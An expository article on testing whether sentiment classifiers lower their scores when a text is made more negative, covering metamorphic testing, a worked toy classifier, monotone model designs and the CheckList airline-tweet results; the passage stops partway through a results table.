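# Directional consistency in sentiment analysis: should making a text more negative ever make a model's prediction more positive?

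## The rule and what counts as breaking it

Sentiment analysis is the automatic reading of opinion in text. A program called a sentiment classifier takes a text, such as a hotel review or a tweet to an airline, and rates how positive or negative it is. Companies use these programs on comments that nobody has time to read. Microsoft's *Transparency note for Sentiment Analysis* gives the example of a store that wants to follow up on every negative review within 24 hours and so needs a quick way to find them.

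Researchers mostly judge a sentiment classifier by its accuracy, which is how often its predictions match labels assigned by people. A directional test needs no labels. Researchers edit a text in a known direction, for example by adding a complaint to a review, and compare the classifier's predictions for the two versions. The directional rule is that the version with the extra complaint should not be rated more positive than the original, whatever the right score for either may be.

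*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found commercial services that broke this rule, even though it sounds too obvious to be worth testing. Failures are hard to interpret. When a score moves the wrong way, either the classifier made a mistake or the edit did not change the text the way the tester thought it did, and the scores alone don't show which.

### What comes out of a classifier

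The simplest output is a label, which can be positive, negative, or sometimes neutral or mixed. The label is usually based on numbers, which don't all mean the same thing.

Many services give probabilities. AWS's *Sentiment*, a help page for Amazon's text-analysis service, shows a text scored 0.95 for "positive", 0.03 for "mixed", 0.014 for "neutral" and 0.009 for "negative", and says the 0.95 means a 95 percent likelihood that the text is positive. Microsoft's service gives three confidence scores that add up to 1. An earlier version, documented in Microsoft's *Text Analytics API (v2.0)*, returned a single number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant no sentiment.

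Other programs give a graded score meant to track how positive the text is, not how sure the program is. SentiStrength, which uses lists of weighted words, rates a text's positive and negative strength separately, each from 1 to 5. *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment* (2018) subtracts one from the other to get a scale from −4 to 4. The service described in Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* returns a score between −1 and 1 for the text's overall leaning and a "magnitude" for the total amount of emotion in it. The Gettysburg Address gets a score of 0.2, which is slightly positive, and a magnitude of 3.6, which indicates a lot of emotion for its length.

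The right test depends on the type of output. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) lists changing "The movie was good" to "The movie was great" among edits that preserve meaning, so the prediction should stay the same. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, use "good" and "excellent" in the same way for a classifier that picks one of three labels. This expectation is fine for labels but wrong for a graded score, because "excellent" should score higher than "good" and a rise from 0.80 to 0.95 would be correct. The same pair of sentences can therefore serve as an invariance test (the edit should not change the prediction) for one program and a directional test for another.

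### The rule, written out

Let $f(x)$ be the sentiment score that a classifier gives to a text $x$, with higher meaning more positive, and let $x'$ be an edited version. The rule is that if $x'$ is at least as negative as $x$, then

$$f(x') \le f(x) + \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance, the amount of wrong-way movement that the tester is willing to forgive. Ribeiro and colleagues use 0.1. A pair of texts that breaks the inequality is a directional violation, and the failure rate is the share of tested pairs that do so. There is a mirror rule for edits that make a text more positive.

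As a made-up example, suppose a model gives the text "The room was small and the shower ran cold" a score of 0.22, and the tester adds "The staff were rude." If the new score is 0.10, the pair passes. If it is 0.27, the score has moved 0.05 in the wrong direction, but this is within the tolerance, so the pair still passes. If it is 0.41, the score has risen by 0.19 and the pair is a violation. Whether the violation changes the label depends on the cutoffs. With a single cutoff at 0.5, both versions are negative. Ribeiro and colleagues count scores between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral for their research models, and with those cutoffs the extra complaint changes the label from negative to neutral.

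In mathematics this is called a monotonicity condition, and people have also tested for it outside text. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) defines it for programs that take in a row of numbers, and uses bank loans to show that a model can break the rule even when it fits data that follow it. In a small table of customers, a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan, and a decision tree reproduces every row correctly. But the tree gives a "high" loan to a childless customer with an income of 30 and a contract of 9, and only a "medium" loan to the same customer with a contract of 10.

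Sharma and Wehrheim have one large advantage, though, because they compare numbers, whose order nobody disputes. Texts have no such order, so somebody has to judge whether $x'$ is more negative than $x$.

### Testing without the right answers

Checking a program by comparing its answers to related questions is older than its use in sentiment analysis. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) named the method and applied it to programs whose answers the tester has no practical way to check. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being whatever tells right outputs from wrong ones. For example, if a program finds the shortest route between two points in a large network, checking that a route is the shortest may be as hard as finding it. But if every link can carry traffic both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A.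 The tester can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again, and if the two distances differ, the program has made an error. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simpler example. Few people can say offhand whether the sine of 28 degrees is 0.4695, but the sine of 388 degrees must be the same.

Sentiment analysis has a worse form of the same problem, because human labels cost money and a graded score may have no correct value to two decimal places. A tester can, however, cheaply make pairs of texts by editing existing ones. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) writes such tests as an implication that whenever a given relation holds between the inputs, another must hold between the outputs. Any unlabelled text can then be the starting point, provided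 that the edit produces the input relation.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the same scheme in a way that makes clear what a failure proves. Suppose a relation $P$ between some inputs implies a relation $Q$ between the *true answers* to them. If the model's answers do not satisfy $Q$, at least one of them is wrong. In their example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament without doing so. If the forecaster gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but you can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

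For sentiment, $P$ is "$x'$ is at least as negative as $x$" and $Q$ is "the true score of $x'$ is no higher than the true score of $x$". Write $y$ and $y'$ for the true scores, assuming for the moment that they exist. Then

$$f(x') - f(x) = [f(x') - y'] + [y' - y] + [y - f(x)]$$

and the middle bracket is zero or less. So the two outer brackets, which are the model's errors on the two texts, must add up to at least the size of the rise, and at least one of them is half the rise or more. In the hotel example the rise was 0.19, so one of the scores is off by at least 0.095. Perhaps the true scores are 0.22 and 0.15 and the classifier misread the added sentence. Perhaps they are 0.45 and 0.41, and the classifier was too harsh on the original review and got the longer one right. The natural thing is to blame the edited text, and the test gives no warrant for it.

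All of this hangs on $P$ being true and on $P$ really implying $Q$. Fluri and colleagues mainly work with what they call hard constraints, where the implication always holds. That choice favours soundness, which means that every failure the test reports is a real one, over completeness, which means that the test finds all the failures there are. A test that flags only the most blatant cases can be perfectly sound and miss nearly everything; a test that flags every pair is complete and useless. They keep the door open to trading some soundness away as models improve and bugs get rarer, with people checking what the looser tests turn up. (Their own tests include one close in shape to the sentiment rule, on whether a worse criminal record can win a defendant bail.)

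The directional rule is incomplete, so a bad program can satisfy it. A program that answers "negative" to everything, with a score of 0, never breaks this rule or the mirror rule. Requiring the score to change isn't enough either. A program that lowers its score slightly for every word in the text would pass every test that adds a complaint, but fail when a test adds a compliment. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a program checker can show an output is wrong, but an output it accepts may still be wrong.

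### Three outcomes, two rules

After an edit that makes a text more negative, the score can do one of three things.

| What the score does | Example | Weak rule: "not more positive" | Strong rule: "must become more negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.40 to 0.25 | obeyed | obeyed |
| Stays where it was | 0.40 to 0.40 | obeyed | broken |
| Rises beyond the tolerance | 0.40 to 0.55 | broken | broken |

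(Sharma and Wehrheim also speak of weak and strong monotonicity, but they mean something else by it: whether the other features of the input stay fixed or may change.)

Writers use both versions of the rule, sometimes in the same paper. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for testing language programs from 44 papers, and their catalogue includes the strong rule for sentiment, that adding negative text should make the output more negative. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) states the weak rule, that adding a positive component should not make the sentiment more negative, and reports an error only when the probability of the wrong label rises past a threshold. However, its example uses the strong rule, treating "I like that pretty girl" as more positive than "I like that girl".

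The strong rule can report a failure even when a classifier is right both times, because scores have a minimum. A furious review scored at 0.01 can barely go lower, and if the classifier outputs only labels, a review already labeled negative can't go lower at all. The weak rule avoids this problem, but the always-negative program passes it. Testers can get the benefits of both by applying the strong rule only to texts that start near the middle of the scale, where a program that responds to the added sentence has room to lower the score.

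Another test of order, also listed by Cho and colleagues, doesn't require the tester to know whether an edit makes a text more positive or more negative. The tester takes two texts, one more positive than the other, adds the same sentence to both, and expects the model's predictions to keep that order. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) puts "Thank you." in front of both "Light, cute and forgettable" and "A masterpiece four years in the making." The tester still has to assume that "Thank you." affects both reviews in much the same way, which isn't guaranteed because it could read as sarcastic in one of them.

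### More negative in what sense?

We have not yet defined "more negative". It could mean that the text contains more complaint in total, that its average tone is worse, or that it would leave a reader with a worse overall verdict. These usually go together, but adding a mild complaint to a furious review increases the total complaint while making the average tone less negative.

Suppose a hotel review has three sentences, each scoring −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the reviewer adds "The pillows were a little flat", which scores −0.2. The total falls from −2.7 to −2.9 because there is more complaint, but the average rises from −0.9 to −0.725 because the tone is milder. The overall verdict is probably still one star. A classifier that averages over sentences would raise its score by 0.175, clearly breaking the rule, even though it computed the average tone correctly. Whether that is a fault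 depends on what the score is for, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how badly the stay went.

Google Cloud reports a text's overall leaning as a score and its total emotion as a separate magnitude. Every expression of emotion, positive or negative, adds to the magnitude, so it tends to grow with the length of the text. Microsoft warns in its transparency note that its document score is a simple aggregate of the sentence scores and may disagree with a human reader, who would give some sentences more weight than others.

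Under Microsoft's rule for the document *label*, adding a negative sentence cannot move the label in the wrong direction, provided the service recognises the sentence as negative and the other sentence labels stay the same. A document is labelled negative if it has at least one negative sentence and the rest are neutral, and mixed if it has both positive and negative sentences. The added sentence therefore changes a neutral document to negative and a positive one to mixed, and leaves a negative or mixed one unchanged. So the same service could pass a directional test on its labels and fail one on its scores.

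Sarcasm can also make the test unreliable, because a sarcastic phrase means the opposite of what it says. Microsoft gives the example "that was awesome", which may be positive or negative depending on who writes it and when. If a tester adds it after "They lost both my bags" to make the text more positive, the complaint becomes more negative. A classifier that lowers its score is correct, but the test will record a violation of the mirror rule. This is a false alarm caused by an invalid edit. An edit can also be invalid without sarcasm. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017), people's ratings put "never good" at −0.542 and "never better" at 0.666, so a program that inserts "never" to make text more negative will sometimes make it more positive.

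A complaint can also be about something other than the subject of the review. Adding "The place next door had bedbugs" to a friendly hotel review adds a complaint and lowers the average tone, but if anything it makes the hotel under review look better. To apply the rule, the tester has to specify what the added text is negative about. Some services report sentiment for each thing a text mentions, which helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Google Cloud's documentation shows such an analysis of a short text by a fan of the singer Marvin Gaye. He scores 0.4 in the sentence calling him the best, −0.2 in the sentence about how sad it was when he died, and 0.1 overall, though most readers would take the sadness as a sign of affection.

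### When a higher probability of "positive" is not a happier reading

Testers often use the probability of the label "positive" as $f$, since that is what the classifier provides. But Microsoft says that the size of its confidence score does not reflect the intensity of the sentiment. People who label texts can rate confidence and intensity separately. The guidelines in *Emotion Ratings* (2021) have annotators rate from 1 to 3 how confident they are that a sentence is emotional, and then separately rate how strong the emotion is.

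"The soup was a bit cold" is a mild but unmistakable complaint, and a classifier might give it a 0.03 chance of being positive. Adding "and the waiter's rudeness was truly spectacular" makes the complaint much stronger but less clear to some readers, and the classifier's score might rise to 0.15. If the score represents the chance that a reader would call the text positive, this rise could be correct. In that case $P$ does not imply $Q$, because the text is more negative and the true probability of "positive" is higher.

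With three labels, the probability of "positive" can also rise when the prediction as a whole becomes more negative, because both "positive" and "negative" can gain probability from "neutral". Suppose a classifier gives "We stayed two nights in room 14" probabilities of 0.05 positive, 0.80 neutral and 0.15 negative. After "I had to laugh at the state of the bathroom" is added, they become 0.17, 0.05 and 0.78. The probability of "positive" has risen by 0.12, which counts as a violation at the usual tolerance, but the probability of "negative" has risen by 0.63. If the score is instead the probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", it falls from −0.10 to −0.61, as it should. The examples here are invented, but the same thing can happen with any classifier that can move probability out of "neutral".

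*Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020) reports some evidence that class probability might measure emotional intensity after all. In over 94 percent of test cases, plainly unemotional posts got a probability between 85 and 99 percent for "not emotional", and difficult ones got between 40 and 60. This looks to me like a finding about confidence, since the two groups differ in how hard the posts are to classify. It does suggest that probability and intensity often rise together, which may be why people still use one to measure the other.

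### A strict rule or a tendency

The case for applying the rule strictly begins with how little it requires. Plain edits, such as adding a flat insult to the end of a complaint, raise none of the difficulties above. Nobody thinks the result is happier, whether in total, on average or as a verdict, and no reader becomes less sure of that verdict. If the model's score rises after such an edit, the model has made an error, and one example is enough to establish it. Zheng and colleagues describe a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correctness, so a violation indicates a fault. Sharma and Wehrheim add a reason that concerns the people affected, which is that monotone decisions can be justified, as in "she gets a larger loan because she has got a higher income". A customer who drops down the queue because she listed one more thing that went wrong has a fair grievance, even if the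 classifier is right for 95 percent of other customers.

A weaker claim would be that more negative texts get lower scores on the whole. This allows for occasional exceptions, but it can hold even when many edits move the score the wrong way. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests language models against a similar requirement, using probability forecasts instead of sentiment. One sentence of positive context raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and one of negative context lowered them by 7 to 10, so the estimates followed the expected tendency. But in a separate set of 96 items, where mounting evidence should have moved five models' estimates steadily in one direction, 27 to 47 percent of items showed a reversal.

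The limited quality of the edits that testers can produce in bulk supports treating the rule as a tendency. Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported violations by hand, covering several language tasks and many kinds of edit, and found that only about 60 percent were real. *GenMorph* (2023) uses the standard term for the rest, false positives, meaning correct behaviour that the test rejects. If two in five reports are false positives, a single reported violation is a reason to inspect the original and edited texts, but not much more.

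A tester can judge individual pairs strictly and still be cautious about the total number of violations, especially when the total is small. If a tester runs 1,000 pairs, the edit might accidentally make the text more positive in 30 of them, so that the classifier is right to raise its score. If the tester counts 50 violations, 30 of them come from these bad edits, and the real failure rate is 2 percent rather than 5. If the tester counts 350, removing the same 30 only lowers the rate from 35 percent to 32.

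## How an added complaint can raise the score: a small classifier worked by hand

Sentiment classifiers in commercial use can have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so it is hard to see why one of them reacts to an insult by raising its score. The causes are easier to follow in a classifier small enough to work out on paper. This one gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of all the words in a text, and turns the total $s$ into a probability of "positive" with the logistic function:

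$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive total gives nearly 1, and a large negative total gives nearly 0. Real programs work this way, but the weights below are invented.

### Words that point the wrong way

Suppose a customer writes to an airline, "your service sucks". With weights of +0.1 for "your", −0.2 for "service" and −1.9 for "sucks", the total is −2.0 and the probability of "positive" is 0.119. A tester then adds "You are lame". If "you" has a weight of +0.4, "are" +0.1 and "lame" −0.3, the total rises to −1.8 and the probability to 0.142, even though the text is now ruder.

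Weights like these can come from ordinary training. Grateful customers write "you are the best", so texts containing "you" and "are" tend to be positive. "Lame" is an insult, but if it appears in only a few training texts, its weight will probably stay near zero.

The lean can be slight. In naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as independent evidence, "you" gets a weight of about +0.4 if 60 percent of the texts containing it are positive (given equal numbers of positive and negative texts overall), because $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models how such a lean arises. It starts with a word unrelated to the label and supposes that whoever collects the data discards a share $r$ of the negative texts containing that word and draws replacements. The positive share among texts with the word becomes $1/(2-r)$, so discarding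 a third is enough to reach 60 percent, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct it.

Real classifiers have misleading weights of this kind. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained a word-weight classifier on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories. On new reviews, all five scored at least 0.90 on F1, a common measure of accuracy. Yet "problems" counted as a sign of a positive review, and "fit" as a sign of a negative one. Buyers of car parts mention fit mostly when a part doesn't fit. Happy customers presumably write "no problems". The classifiers used single words and ignored very common ones, so they may have dropped the "no".

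These weights make the classifiers more accurate because they reflect which reviews contain the word. A directional test instead measures how a particular review's score changes when somebody adds the word. "We had problems" is a complaint, but the word "problems" raises the score.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to separate the two. In their film-review classifier, "spielberg" had a positive weight, and "seagal" (the actor Steven Seagal) had a more negative weight than "failure". They looked for pairs of sentences in which different words appear in similar contexts. The label changed when "rare" replaced "refreshing" in "it's refreshing to see a movie that", but not when "kevin" replaced "spielberg". Removing the words their method flagged as misleading could improve accuracy on the sentences those words hurt most, such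 as negative ones that mention Spielberg. This supports the explanation, though they measured accuracy, not directional violations.

Neural networks can learn the same associations, even though they don't have one fixed weight per word. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, found that misleading associations move unrelated words closer together in a network's internal representation of vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, words that leaned toward a label in the training data raised the probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words that didn't. On another, the difference was only about 2 points. Neither dataset is about sentiment, and a one-word input has no context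 that could offset the word's effect.

### What a tolerance of 0.1 lets through

The probability rises from 0.119 to 0.142, too small an increase to count as a violation at a tolerance of 0.1. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same added words move the probability by different amounts depending on the text's starting probability.

| Total before | Probability before | After an addition worth +0.2 | After an addition worth +0.5 |
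|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.182 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Only the rise from 0.50 to 0.62 is a violation. An addition worth +0.2 can never cause one, because it raises the probability by at most 0.05, even near the middle of the curve. The test can catch an addition only if it is worth more than about +0.4. At +0.5, the test catches it on texts that start between roughly 0.23 and 0.67. On a text with a total of −4.0, the addition must be worth about +2.0 for the test to catch it.

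A low failure rate on very angry texts is therefore weak evidence that the weights are sound. Even a change of label can fall within the tolerance. If the total rises from −0.1 to +0.1, the probability rises from 0.475 to 0.525, which changes the label from "negative" to "positive" at a cutoff of 0.5. Small rises can also add up to a violation. Adding four copies of "You are lame" to the original complaint raises its probability from 0.119 to 0.231, which is a violation, although no single copy causes one.

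For a classifier with two labels, a tester can avoid the distortion by converting each probability back into a total, $s = \ln(p/(1-p))$, and comparing the totals. This makes sense when looking for faulty weights, but someone who only wants to know whether the scores are good enough for sorting complaints may reasonably ignore a rise of 0.02.

### Averaging

A score can rise even when the classifier gives every part of the text the right sign, as with the hotel review and its flat pillows. Suppose a classifier scores each clause and averages the results. A text worth −3 followed by a clause worth −0.5 averages −1.75, so the probability of a positive label rises from 0.047 to 0.148, an increase just over the tolerance. A classifier that adds the two scores gets −3.5, and its probability falls to 0.029.

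Many neural networks average somewhere inside, because texts vary in length and later parts of the network need an input of fixed size. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Set Functions*, give the general form

$$f(x) = \rho\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi(x_m)\right)$$

where $\phi$ scores each of the $M$ items in the input, such as words or phrases, and $\rho$ turns the average into a prediction. A model of this form doesn't have to dilute strong complaints. If the number of items is itself an input, the model can learn to multiply the average back up into a sum. Whether trained sentiment classifiers do so is a separate matter, and the experiments by Cotter and colleagues, on subjects such as search queries and wine scores, don't test it. Averaging will certainly raise the score in a classifier whose last step is a plain average of clause scores. In a large network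 it is only a plausible explanation.

### Words that change each other's meaning

The toy classifier gives "bad" the same weight whether or not "not" comes before it. Networks that process the whole text can take the "not" into account. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) measures how much one word's effect on a prediction depends on another word. It compares two networks on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, which was trained on a large body of text before the film reviews, predicted positive with 98.2 percent confidence. A simpler network trained only on the reviews predicted negative with 97.6 percent confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" together pushed the prediction up, although "bad" on its own is negative. DistilBERT was also more accurate, at 91 percent against 82 percent.

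The same ability can also let an added complaint raise the score. After "Haha, good one", the words "You are lame" are probably friendly teasing. In "My brother calls you the worst airline in Europe, and I can't think why", the writer quotes an insult but disagrees with it. In a review of a new lounge, "The old lounge was a disgrace" praises the new one by contrast. A higher score could be right in all three cases, which would make the edit invalid. The model is wrong when it applies such a reading without support, for instance by treating "You are lame" as teasing when it follows "your service sucks".

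Janizek and colleagues also found that when several negative adjectives describe the same noun, each one matters less to the prediction. This needn't break the weak rule, because a fifth negative adjective can have almost no effect without raising the score. It could break the strong rule, which requires the score to fall. Their measurements show that words interact in sentiment networks, but don't show that a misread joke or quotation caused any particular violation.

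A tester who finds a violation can narrow down the cause with two more runs. The first run scores only the added words. In the toy classifier, "You are lame" alone gets 0.55, which suggests misleading weights. The second run replaces the complaint with a neutral sentence, such as "We flew on Tuesday". If averaging is the cause, the neutral sentence should raise the score even more than the mild complaint did, since −3 and 0 average −1.5. If the added words score low alone and the neutral sentence changes nothing, the most likely cause is an interaction.

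### A classifier that cannot break the rule

It is possible to build a classifier in which none of this can happen. The designer adds up the weights, so there is no averaging and no interaction, and forbids positive weights on the words that an edit may add. Let $v(w)$ be the weight of a word $w$, and let $x'$ be the text $x$ with the permitted words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ added. Then

$$s(x') = s(x) + v(w_1) + \dots + v(w_k) \le s(x) \quad \text{because every } v(w_i) \le 0,$$

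$$f(x') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x')}} \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}} = f(x) \quad \text{because the logistic function is increasing.}$$

The rule applies to every text, with a tolerance of zero. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) defines a monotone classifier in much the same way, for features that are either present or absent. An input that has all the features of another, and perhaps more, cannot get a lower decision. Here the direction is reversed, so extra words cannot raise the decision.

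In the toy classifier, the weights of "you" and "are" might drop to 0 while "lame" keeps its −0.3. Adding "You are lame" then lowers the total from −2.0 to −2.3 and the probability from 0.119 to 0.091. If the classifier must also satisfy the mirror rule for added compliments, "you" and "are" have to be 0, because they also appear in "You are great". The proof covers only additions, so an edit that deletes or replaces a word can still raise the score.

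The guarantee makes the classifier misread "not bad". Suppose "bad" has a weight of −1.5 and "good" +1.5. Complaints often contain "not", so its weight can't be positive, and we can set it at −0.5. "Not bad" then scores −2.0, which is worse than "bad", and "not good" scores +1.0, which is still positive. With a weight of 0 for "not", "not bad" would score the same as "bad". A special weight of +2.5 for the phrase "not bad" would fix the reading but break the guarantee, because inserting "not" before "bad" would raise the score. The score should rise in this case, since the text has become more positive, but the guarantee doesn't allow any added "not" to raise it. Any classifier that satisfies the guarantee must therefore get "not bad" wrong.

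A compromise is to score each sentence with a network and add up the scores. The network can score "not bad" correctly, and a new sentence with a negative score always lowers the total. But the network could still give "You are lame" a positive score, and the classifier could no longer recognise sarcasm that depends on an earlier sentence.

### What monotone classifiers have cost in practice

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured the loss of accuracy for spam filters, where the problem is similar. A spammer can lower an email's spam score by adding harmless-looking words. Adding the seven most helpful words got every spam message past ordinary word-weight filters on one dataset, and four words were enough on the other. Fleshman and colleagues then allowed words to count only as evidence for spam, which made the attack impossible.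 Accuracy fell from 96.5 to 82.6 percent on the first dataset and from 99.7 to 93.6 percent on the second. A sentiment classifier might lose less, because it would need the restriction only on words that complaints may add. But good reviews depend on praise more than ordinary email depends on harmless-looking words, which could make the loss larger.

Their malware detector read files padded to a fixed length and had learned to treat the padding as slightly suspicious. Adding harmless content to a file displaced some of the padding, and 0.6 percent of malicious files escaped detection this way. The same could happen to a sentiment classifier with a length limit if an added complaint pushes an earlier one out of the text the classifier processes.

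If words can only lower the score, a long review also tends to score lower because it contains more words. *Mistake-Driven Learning in Text Categorization* describes the same problem for a classifier with only positive weights, and reduces it by scaling down each word's strength as the document gets longer. In a sentiment classifier, this scaling would bring back the dilution that summing was meant to avoid.

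Other researchers have kept more of the accuracy by guaranteeing less. Cotter and colleagues guarantee that increasing a chosen feature of an item already in the input never lowers the prediction. But they average over items, so adding a new one can still move the prediction the wrong way. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, constrain only some of the layers in a small language model. They leave the attention layers free because those layers combine words and so can handle negation, and they claim no guarantee for the model as a whole. Word swaps chosen to do the most damage succeeded against the constrained model 19 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the same model without the constraint. But the task was summarising news articles, so we can learn little from this result about added complaints.

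| Work | Task and measure | Without the constraint | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman and colleagues | Spam, 2006 dataset, accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Spam, 2007 dataset, accuracy | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Malware (short byte sequences), accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Cotter and colleagues | Intent of search queries, accuracy | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Cooper and colleagues | News summaries, overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-L) | 25.0 | 24.2 |

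The alternative is to train a network without constraints and check afterwards whether it is monotone. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that this check is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, which means proving that small changes to the input cannot change the output. For some common kinds of network, existing checkers aren't guaranteed to find every violation. Sharma and Wehrheim search for violations instead of trying to prove that there are none. They train a decision tree to imitate the model, use a logic solver to find violations in the tree, and test those inputs on the model itself. If none of them is a violation there, they retrain the tree on the results and search again. The search needs inputs with a known order, so it doesn't apply directly to text.

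## Airline tweets with an insult added: the CheckList tests

Testing for directional violations requires pairs of texts where nobody disputes which is more negative. Ribeiro and colleagues made such pairs by adding short insults, such as "You are lame." or "I abhor you.", to unlabelled tweets that customers had sent to airlines. They then compared the scores that five sentiment classifiers gave before and after the addition. A classifier failed if its score rose by more than 0.1.

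Three of the classifiers were commercial services: Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend. The other two were research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both had learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, and Ribeiro and colleagues used versions trained further on sentences from film reviews.

The tests are part of a larger method, CheckList, for which Ribeiro and colleagues received the Best Overall Paper award at ACL 2020, a large conference on language technology. They queried the services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. In a 2021 summary, they gave the same figures and reported no new run. A brief search turned up no rerun on later versions of the services. The companies have had more than six years to change the services, so the figures describe the 2019 versions, not today's.

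### Three kinds of test

CheckList is based on a practice from software engineering, where testers often judge a program only by what it returns for a given input. This suits commercial services, because customers can't look inside them. The tester draws up a table in which each row is an ability a classifier should have, such as recognising common emotional words, handling negation, or ignoring the names of people and places. The columns are three types of test.

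A minimum functionality test is a set of short, easy texts whose correct labels the tester knows in advance. Testers often generate the texts from a template. One template has slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and produces sentences like "I didn't love the food", which should all be labeled negative. Google's service failed on 76.4 percent of these sentences.

For one invariance test, Ribeiro and colleagues changed "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet from a customer who wanted JetBlue to be the first airline to fly to Cuba.

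CheckList calls a directional test a "directional expectation test." Ribeiro and colleagues used the weak rule for the tweets, so an unchanged score passes.

### Why add the phrase at the end?

Adding a sentence is about the safest edit a tester can make, because it leaves the original text's grammar and word meanings unchanged. The tester can also check a short list of phrases by eye once, whereas replacing words inside 500 tweets would require 500 separate checks. "You are lame" is an insult after almost any tweet, and "you" normally means the airline because customers address these tweets to it.

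In a few pairs, the added insult might still not make the tweet more negative. If a tweet names two airlines and praises one at the expense of the other, "you" could mean either. The insult could also be friendly teasing, though people presumably tease airlines less than they tease friends.

Adding a compliment is a riskier test than adding an insult, because "You are brilliant" will sound sarcastic after a tweet like "stuck because staff took a break? Not happy". So a failure after an insult is better evidence against a classifier than a failure after a compliment.

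The edited tweets can also read oddly. At least one classifier failed on "@JetBlue all day. I abhor you." Here "all day" probably means that the writer would choose JetBlue every time, so the edited tweet contradicts itself. It is still more negative than the original, and a classifier that raises its score by more than 0.1 is still wrong. But few customers write like this, so a company can't tell from the failure rate on such texts how many real complaints its classifier would misclassify.

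### From tweets to failure rates

To test a new classifier with the code released for *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), testers are asked to supply four numbers for each text: the label (0 for negative, 1 for neutral, 2 for positive) and the probabilities of the three labels. The release also includes stored predictions from the five original classifiers, which testers can load in the same way.

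Google's service returns a score from −1 to 1 instead of three probabilities, and the instructions don't explain the conversion. If the score was rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 on the common scale would be a rise of 0.2 on Google's own. Probabilities also change very little near 0 and 1. The same tolerance can therefore be stricter for one classifier than for another, so the companies' results can't be compared as precisely as they are reported.

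The tolerance also works differently in the two kinds of test. A classifier fails an invariance test only if its label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1, but that movement is enough to fail a directional test even if the label stays the same.

A sample directional test in the CheckList instructions, written for a classifier with two labels, compares the probability of "positive" before and after the edit, with a tolerance of 0.1. With a third label, "neutral", the probability of "positive" can rise as that of "neutral" falls, so the failure rate could depend on whether the test measures "positive" alone or the balance between "positive" and "negative". Ribeiro and colleagues say only that a tweet fails if sentiment goes up by more than 0.1, without specifying the measure.

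The file of test texts is named "tests_n500", which suggests 500 cases per test. The published rates are consistent with this, since one failure in 500 is 0.2 percent and all ten directional failure rates are multiples of 0.2 percent. Google's 34.6 percent would then be 173 tweets and Microsoft's 0.8 percent would be 4. With samples of this size, Google's rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a classifier with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 percent.

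A case is not necessarily a single pair, though. The sample test in the code adds three different complaints to each text and treats the original and its edited versions as one case. If one bad phrase is enough to fail the case, the failure rate per tweet will be higher than the failure rate per pair. Suppose a tester adds ten phrases to every tweet, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of causing a failure. The share of tweets that fail is then

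$$1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 0.34$$

Real failures would tend to cluster on the same tweets, so the gap would be smaller than this, but a classifier that fails on 34.6 percent of tweets may still get well over 65.4 percent of the individual pairs right.

### The failure rates

The table shows the two directional tests and two others that help interpret them. One adds a random web link or Twitter handle, which should not change the prediction. The other uses short sentences with obvious sentiment, such as "I despised that aircraft".

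| Classifier | Added insult | Added compliment | Added link or handle | Short, obvious sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.8% | 12.6% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
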